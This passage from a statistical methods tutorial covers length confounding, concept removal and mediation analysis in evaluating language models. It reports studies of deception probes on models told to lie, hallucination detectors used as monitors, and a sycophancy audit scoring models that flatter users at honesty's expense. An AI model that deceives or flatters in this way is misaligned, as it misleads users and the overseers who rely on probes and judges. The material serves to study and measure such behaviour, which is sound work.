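The classifier's drop remained after the adjustment (interval −0.35 to −0.03). The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, so anything a longer answer adds after that can't raise its score. This cutoff limits one path from length to the score without relying on a fitted slope, which is another reason to doubt that length explains the drop.

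The estimate at equal length is still uncertain, because nearly every answer became shorter and the regression has to extrapolate. A simpler prompt-by-prompt comparison gave −0.22 (*p* = 0.06). The classifier is also crude, since it never predicted the middle of its three levels on 617 test items. Jisun reasonably concludes that shorter answers alone don't explain the drop, and doesn't claim that the direction encodes only understanding.

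### Residualising a probe score

To residualise a probe's score against length, an analyst regresses the score on length and keeps what is left over:

residual = score − *β* · length

Here *β* is the slope from the regression. The residual is uncorrelated with length, so it may look like a purer measure of the target, the property the probe is supposed to detect.

But suppose the probe is perfect, so that its score equals the target *T* and it does not use length. If *T* and length have correlation *ρ*, the residual's correlation with *T* is √(1 − *ρ*²). That is 0.6 when *ρ* is 0.8, and 0.31 when *ρ* is 0.95, so the perfect probe now looks mediocre or poor. No other adjustment can do better, because √(1 − *ρ*²) is the highest correlation with *T* that any score uncorrelated with length can have.

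If the target and length are correlated only because of how the dataset was assembled, it's better to test the probe on data without that correlation. If the target causes the length, the correlation will also be present when the probe is used, and residualising discards part of the signal the probe was built to detect.

Jisun residualised the empathy probes against a score for the surface wording of the text. The probes separated high-empathy from low-empathy texts by 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations before the adjustment and by 0.7 to 1.1 after it. The wording score therefore doesn't account for all of the separation. The part that disappeared wasn't necessarily spurious, though, because a text expresses empathy through its wording:

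empathy expressed → wording → activation

The wording came before the activation but is still a mediator. As with the length of image prompts, a control has to precede the treatment, not just the measurement. Jisun also steered with the original direction rather than a residualised one, and so claims an adjusted result only for detection.

### Length and correctness in detectors

Response length strongly predicts hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements. For one model and dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate rises from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. A long response may contain more errors because it makes more claims, a model may ramble because it lacks the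 facts, or a hard question may lead to both a longer response and more errors. Residualising against length treats all three effects as nuisance variation.

Someone choosing a monitoring tool can avoid this problem by asking what a probe adds to a word count. This is a question about prediction, like the one in the agent-safety audit, so comparing responses of equal length can answer it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) makes this comparison for probes on a second model that reads the finished response, so length is fixed before the activations occur. Length alone had an AUROC (the probability that a detector ranks a hallucinated response above a sound one) of 0.664. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 overall and 0.881 when responses were compared only within tenths of the length distribution, so the probe adds a great deal of information beyond length.

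*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares an activation-based detector with an outside judge in four groups of responses divided by length. The detector scored higher in every group, with scores from 0.955 to 0.980 against the judge's 0.894 to 0.968. It also scored higher on the longest tenth of responses, 0.865 to 0.803, but that result is inconclusive because it covers only 31 responses.

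Adjusting for correctness can change what a correlation measures. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests whether a confidence score from the first token of an answer merely tracks how long the answer will be. Wrong answers tended to be longer and less confident, so the researchers calculated partial correlations that adjust for correctness. On one question set, the correlation between confidence and length was between −0.13 and −0.16 across three models before the adjustment and between −0.02 and −0.04 after it. On another, it stayed at −0.17 and −0.18 for two of the models. But correctness comes after the first token and may be a collider, so a partial correlation near zero doesn't prove that confidence and length are unconnected apart from correctness.

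Excluding cases where a model failed to lie could have hidden an important result about deception probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) instructed models to answer factual questions falsely, but they gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of cases. Kumar kept these cases to avoid selection bias and scored them separately. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 for false answers and 0.999 for correct answers in a 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in a 27-billion-parameter one. A probe that detected false statements should have done much worse on the correct answers. This probe may instead detect an intention to deceive, or simply the instruction to lie.

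Kumar also residualised against entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, and AUROC changed by at most 0.004. This suggests that the probe detects more than entropy, but the adjustment couldn't show whether the probe was relying on features of the prompt.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Some researchers remove the nuisance from the activations themselves. For a direction *w* of length 1, they replace each activation *x* with

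*x* − (*x* · *w*)*w*

which leaves nothing along *w*. The difficulty lies in finding a direction that contains only the nuisance.

Researchers often used to remove a nuisance by training a probe to predict it, removing the probe's direction, and repeating until no probe could succeed. This can go wrong when the nuisance and the target are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for the nuisance may then also use the target's features, even if the nuisance's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

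Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *m* for the target and *p* for the nuisance, and the probe learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing that direction changes the first coordinate from *m* to 0.64*m* − 0.48*p*, so a classifier that relied only on *m* now depends on the nuisance as well. If *m* is 1 and *p* is 2, the coordinate becomes −0.32, and a classifier that uses its sign gives the opposite answer.

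In one experiment, the target was whether a sentence contained a number word, such as "fifteen", and the nuisance was sentence length. The researchers made the sentences with number words longer. They started with a classifier that didn't use length, so removing length should have made no difference. Repeatedly removing length eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, and did so faster when length and the target were more strongly correlated. Stopping as soon as accuracy began to fall could leave a classifier that depended on length more than the original did.

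Accuracy fell here even though the classifier had never used the removed concept. This undermines researchers' common inference that a model was using a concept if its accuracy falls when the concept is removed from its activations.

Newer methods such as LEACE, from 2023, work without training a probe. They calculate how each part of the activation covaries with the nuisance, then remove the resulting direction while changing the activations as little as possible. But if the target causes the nuisance, that direction also contains the target. Suppose the activations hold the two quantities from the thoroughness example, thoroughness *T* with variance 3 and random variation *e* with variance 1, and length is *T* + *e*. Their covariances with length are 3 and 1, so the direction to remove points mostly along thoroughness. What remains is proportional to *T* − 3*e*, whose correlation with thoroughness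 is only 0.5, which is again the limit √(1 − *ρ*²).

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposed SPLICE, which removes the nuisance but preserves the activations' covariance with the target. In the thoroughness example, SPLICE would give exactly *T* − 3*e*. Its covariance with *T* is 3, as before, but its variance is 12 instead of 3, so the correlation is still 0.5. Holstege and colleagues also prove that an ordinary linear classifier, retrained without regularisation on the edited activations, makes the same predictions whether the activations were edited with SPLICE or LEACE.

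The choice of method matters more when the rest of the model stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues tried to stop Llama models from using stereotypes about professions when choosing between "he" and "she", while keeping factual cues such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each kind of cue multiplied the odds of "he" in two of the models.

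| Model and edit | Stereotype | Factual cue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| With LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| With SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| With LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| With SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

Both edits greatly reduced the use of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the factual information. But SPLICE still changed the use of factual cues, which fell by about 30% in one model and rose by more than half in the other.

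SPLICE also requires labels for the target and assumes that the target's direction doesn't coincide with the nuisance's. In Alam's short responses, where the unfair label and naming a group were almost the same variable, the two directions would nearly coincide, and no edit could cleanly remove one and keep the other. A researcher in that position needs examples that have one property without the other. Kumar and colleagues suggest counterfactual examples, like the rewritten pairs that other researchers used to study length bias.

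## Estimating and reporting when the variable's role is disputed

Sometimes nobody has examples that separate two properties, and people looking at the same results disagree about the control variable's role. A June 2026 audit of Google's Gemini models left such a question open.

### Length in a sycophancy audit

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models on 350 prompts that invite sycophancy, which here means pleasing the user at the expense of honesty. Each model answered with no special instruction, with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and with a longer reasoning protocol. A judge, itself one of the eight models, scored each response from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. The short instruction lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16.

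In a sample of 1,200 responses, longer ones tended to get higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of +0.178. The correlation was +0.548 for prompts in which the user claimed authority to push a false statement and +0.510 for unethical requests. But it was −0.163 for prompts in which the user demanded praise for their abilities.

Keough gives two possible explanations. Flattery may take up space:

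response length ← flattery → sycophancy score

Or the judge may give long responses higher scores because they are long:

flattery → sycophancy score ← response length

If the short instruction also made responses shorter, and the judge scores long responses higher, then part of the fall from 2.21 to 1.16 is due to length rather than reduced flattery.

Keough argues that a judge biased by length alone would produce a positive correlation in every category. That's right, but a judge that responds to both length and flattery could produce a negative correlation in a category where the most flattering responses were short, as they were when users demanded praise. With standardised variables, suppose flattery has an effect of 0.7 on the score and length has an effect of 0.2. The correlation between length and score is then 0.2 + 0.7*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between flattery and length,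 so it is 0.55 when *ρ* is 0.5 and −0.15 when *ρ* is −0.5. An unbiased judge could produce almost the same correlations. If flattery has an effect of 0.8 and length has none, the correlation is 0.55 when *ρ* is 0.69 and −0.16 when *ρ* is −0.2.

A third possibility is that these correlations arise from pooling responses written under different instructions. An instruction to challenge the user, for example, may produce answers that are both shorter and less flattering. Comparing only responses from the same model under the same instruction would remove that source of association, and the audit's existing data are enough to do this.

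### Experiments that separate the explanations

The two graphs differ in which arrows they contain, and a researcher can test each arrow by changing the variable at its start.

| What the researcher changes | If flattery takes up space | If the judge scores length |
|---|---|---|
| Length, with flattery held fixed | Score stays the same | Score rises |
| Flattery, with length left free | Length rises | Length stays the same |

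If both rise, both explanations are partly right, and the first experiment measures the judge's bias. Keough likewise recommends a study that holds length fixed by construction.

For the first experiment, the researcher could use rewritten pairs, with the same compliments in the short and long versions. She would have to define "the same flattery" beforehand, because adding 200 neutral words to a response with three compliments leaves the number of compliments unchanged but makes them a smaller share of the text. A judge might reasonably consider the longer version less sycophantic.

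A *factorial* experiment, which assigns two things independently, can also show whether the judge's reaction to length depends on flattery. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, recommend such a design for mediators. In their example, a survey asks people to rate hypothetical Supreme Court nominees of different races. Some respondents learn only the nominee's race and may guess the party from it. Others also learn the party, which the researchers assign at random. The first group's ratings give the total effect of race, and the second group's give its effect when the party is known. In their application, the party that respondents inferred could explain most of the effect of race.

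A language model study could follow this design by adding prompts without a length target to an experiment like Han's. If models miss the target, or respondents don't believe what they read, the comparison is still informative about the effects of the assignment, as Acharya and colleagues show, but not about the effects of the mediator itself.

### Estimating a controlled direct effect

If an experiment on the mediator isn't possible, an analyst may still be able to estimate the controlled direct effect from observed data. She needs to make two assumptions about confounding:

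- Her pre-treatment controls block every back-door path between the treatment and the outcome.
- No unmeasured variable confounds the mediator and the outcome, once she accounts for the treatment, the pre-treatment controls and any relevant variables that arose between the treatment and the mediator.

If both versions of a model answer the same prompts, the first assumption holds by design. The second doesn't, because nobody assigned the mediator.

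The second assumption causes a problem when the treatment affects the confounder. In the thoroughness example, the new training raised thoroughness *T* by 1, length was *L* = *T* + *e*, and the judge's score was *S* = *T* + 0.2*L*. A regression that omits thoroughness overstates length's effect on the score, but adding thoroughness removes the training's effect from the estimate.

| Estimate | Training's coefficient | What it measures |
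|---|---|---|
| Regression on training | 1.2 | Total effect on the score |
| Regression on training and length | 0.25 | Neither the total nor the direct effect |
| Regression on training, length and thoroughness | 0 | Effect that bypasses both length and thoroughness |
| Sequential g-estimation | 1 | Direct effect at a fixed length |

*Sequential g-estimation* avoids the difficulty by using thoroughness to estimate the effect of length, then leaving it out when estimating the effect of training. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, brought the method from biostatistics to political scientists, who often control for a variable on the causal pathway to see whether an effect disappears. Suppose the analyst has had experts rate the thoroughness of every response. She would then take these steps:

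1. Regress the score on training, length, thoroughness and any pre-treatment controls. Keep only the coefficient on length, which is 0.2.
2. Choose the length at which she wants the direct effect, say *l*, and subtract 0.2 × (*L* − *l*) from every score. This gives the score each response would have had at length *l* with its thoroughness unchanged.
3. Regress these new scores on training and the pre-treatment controls, without length or thoroughness. The coefficient on training is the direct effect, which is 1.
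4. Repeat all the steps on many resamples of the prompts to get an interval. The ordinary standard error from step 3 would ignore the uncertainty in the 0.2.

If the judge's reaction to length differs between the two versions, step 1 needs a term for that difference, step 2 has to subtract it too, and the answer depends on *l*.

The basic method also assumes that length has the same effect at every level of thoroughness. A judge that rewards length only in thorough answers would violate this assumption. Zhou and Wodtke (2018) propose *regression-with-residuals*, which can allow the effect of length to vary with thoroughness. In the simple linear case, the analyst first subtracts the training's average effect from thoroughness, leaving *u*, the part that training didn't cause. She then regresses the score on training, length and *u*. Since *S* = *X* + *u* + 0.2*L*, the coefficient on training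 is again 1.

Neither method can make up for a poor measure of thoroughness. If the experts' ratings contain random error with variance 1, the same as that of *e*, the coefficient on length in step 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.63, because it still includes part of the effect of thoroughness. The estimated direct effect falls to 0.57, which is better than 0.25 but still well short of 1.

With no measure of thoroughness at all, the analyst can try a range of values for the judge's reaction to length. In a linear model without interactions,

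direct effect = total effect on score − *b* × total effect on length

where *b* is the number of points that the judge gives for each unit of length. She can estimate both total effects without adjustment, so only *b* is in doubt. Here the direct effect is 1.2 − *b*, which stays positive unless *b* exceeds 1.2. She can then ask whether a judge is likely to be that biased, or measure *b* with rewritten responses.

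### Why the drop in a coefficient isn't the share mediated

Analysts often subtract the adjusted coefficient from the unadjusted one and call the difference the part of the effect that runs through the mediator. In the thoroughness example, this gives 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95, or 79% of the total. This is wrong because the adjusted coefficient, 0.25, isn't the direct effect. Length itself adds only 0.2 to the score, which is 17% of the total.

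Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect can mislead even when the direct effect is correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, both before and after new training. The training raises the score of long answers by 2 points and leaves the score of short ones unchanged, so its total effect is 1 point. With every answer held short, the direct effect is zero, and the subtraction attributes the whole effect to length, even though the training didn't change the length of any answer. With every answer held long, the direct effect is 2 points, and the "share mediated" is −100%.

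As Acharya and colleagues explain, the difference between the total effect and a controlled direct effect combines two things:

total effect − controlled direct effect = indirect effect + interaction

The *indirect effect* comes from the treatment changing the mediator. The *interaction* arises because the treatment works differently at different values of the mediator. Their sum is called the *eliminated effect*, because it is the part of the total effect that goes away when the mediator is fixed. It can be worth reporting under that name. For example, a company that plans to limit its assistant to short answers needs to know how much of a benefit it will lose, whether through the indirect effect or the interaction.

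The indirect effect needs stronger assumptions. For length, it is how much the score would change if each of the new version's answers went from the length the old version would have produced to its own length, with everything else about the answer held fixed. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024) note in *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* that data can't identify such effects without further modelling assumptions when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome. Thoroughness is such a confounder, so the 17% can be calculated only because the example is linear and has no interactions. An analyst who can't defend those assumptions should report the total and direct effects and omit the percentage.

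### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders that needs only ordinary regression output. They found that of 64 political science papers from 2017 that described a non-experimental strategy for finding a causal effect, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

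In the sycophancy audit, the effect in question is that of length on the judge's score, and the suspected confounder is flattery. Two quantities describe its strength:

- *R*²_L is the share of the variation in length that flattery explains.
- *R*²_S is the share of the variation in the score that flattery explains after the regression has accounted for length.

If the regression includes other controls, both shares refer to the variation that remains after accounting for them. The bias from leaving flattery out then has size

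|bias| = standard error × √[*df* × *R*²_S × *R*²_L / (1 − *R*²_L)]

where the standard error is that of the coefficient on length and *df* is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of cases minus the number of coefficients. Let *t* be the coefficient divided by its standard error, and let *f* = *t* / √*df*. A bias in the same direction as the coefficient accounts for all of it when

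*R*²_S × *R*²_L / (1 − *R*²_L) = *f*²

If flattery explains the same share of both variables, solving this equation for that share gives the *robustness value*:

*RV* = ½[√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²]

A rank correlation is an ordinary correlation between ranks, so we can apply the formula to a regression of score rank on length rank. With one predictor and correlation *r*, *f*² = *r*² / (1 − *r*²). The audit's overall correlation of 0.178 gives *f*² = 0.0327 and *RV* = 0.165. If flattery explains 16.5% of the variation in length and 16.5% of the variation in score that length leaves unexplained, it accounts for the whole correlation.

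That requirement is easy to meet for the score, since the judge is supposed to measure something close to flattery. If flattery explains half of the remaining variation in the score, it has to explain only 6% of the variation in length. The overall correlation is therefore very weak evidence that the judge is biased.

The correlation of 0.548 for claims of authority is harder to explain in this way, because its robustness value is 47%. But flattery may not be the only common cause. Compliance could be another, since a model that goes along with a request may have a lot to write, while one that refuses may need only a sentence or two. The instruction the model received could also affect both length and score. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain in *sensemakr*, their guide to software for the method, that several confounders together can bias an estimate no more than a single confounder that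 explains the same shares of variation. It seems possible that flattery, compliance and the instruction could jointly reach 47%.

The software can also compare a hidden confounder with a measured one. For example, if an analyst argues that nothing she left out is more than twice as strongly related to length and score as the prompt's category is, the software gives the largest bias such a confounder could cause. Using the measured variable's own shares of variation directly can understate the possible bias.

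### Uncertainty about the coefficient and about the graph

The audit's figure of 0.178 is uncertain because it comes from a sample. The same prompts recur across models and instructions, so the responses aren't independent. Keough estimates that the full set of 8,830 responses carries about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The sample of 1,200 has fewer responses per prompt, so dependence matters less there. Applying the same correction to the sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.24.

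This interval describes how precisely the data determine the correlation, but not how much of the correlation is judge bias. More data would narrow the interval without settling that. For a given correlation, the robustness value is the same with 1,200 responses or a million, because the sample size cancels out of *f*.

Sensitivity analysis addresses one possible error in the graph, a missing confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett assume that adjusting for the missing variable would produce the estimate the analyst wants. If she has wrongly adjusted for a mediator, a high robustness value means only that a missing confounder would have to be strong to explain away her estimate of the wrong quantity.

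When colleagues disagree about the causal graph, it's better to report the estimate under each graph than to average the estimates. In the thoroughness example, the same data were consistent with a true gain of 1 under one graph and 0.25 under another. The average, about 0.63, is wrong under both. If every plausible graph leads to the same decision, the colleagues don't have to settle the dispute, and if the decisions differ, they can see which arrow they need to test.

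### What to report

1. State the effect wanted and the decision it will inform.
2. Show the graph, including important causes that nobody measured. If people disagree about an arrow, show each version.
3. Give the unadjusted and adjusted estimates with their intervals, and say what question each one answers.
4. Show how much the groups overlap on the control. If the control is a filter, show how many cases each group lost, and give bounds if the outcome exists only for the cases that remain.
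5. Say which result would change the conclusion. Write this down before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the more convenient estimate afterwards.

Here is how the analyst from the opening example might fill this in, with invented figures.

1. The team is choosing which version to release. The product doesn't limit length, so the team wants the total effect of the new training on answer quality. It measures quality by a judge's score from 1 to 10, minus any points that the judge gives for length alone.

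2. The team agrees on these paths but not on how much of the extra length is padding:

   new training → better content → score

   new training → better content → length → score

   new training → padding → length → score

   Both versions answered the same 500 prompts, so differences between prompts can't confound the comparison.

3. The new version's answers averaged 310 words and the old version's 220. In a separate test with rewritten answers, the judge gave 0.10 points (interval 0.04 to 0.16) for every 100 words of filler. The extra 90 words therefore account for about 0.09 points.

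   | Estimate | Gain in points (95% interval) | Question it answers |
   |---|---|---|
   | Unadjusted | 0.60 (0.48 to 0.72) | How much higher does the judge score the new version as written? |
   | Adjusted for observed length | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | How much higher does it score the new version among answers that happened to be equally long? |
   | Minus measured length bias | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64) | How much higher would it score the new version if length alone earned nothing? |

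4. The middle 90% of answers ran from 120 to 380 words for the old version and from 180 to 470 for the new one. Above 380 words, the length-adjusted estimate relies mostly on extrapolation.

5. Before the test, the team decided to keep the old version if the interval for the third estimate extended below 0.2. The interval starts at 0.38, so the team recommends the new version. The gain would disappear only if the judge gave 0.67 points per 100 words of filler, almost seven times the measured bias. If the rewrites accidentally added useful content, the true bias is smaller than 0.10 and the gain is larger than 0.51.
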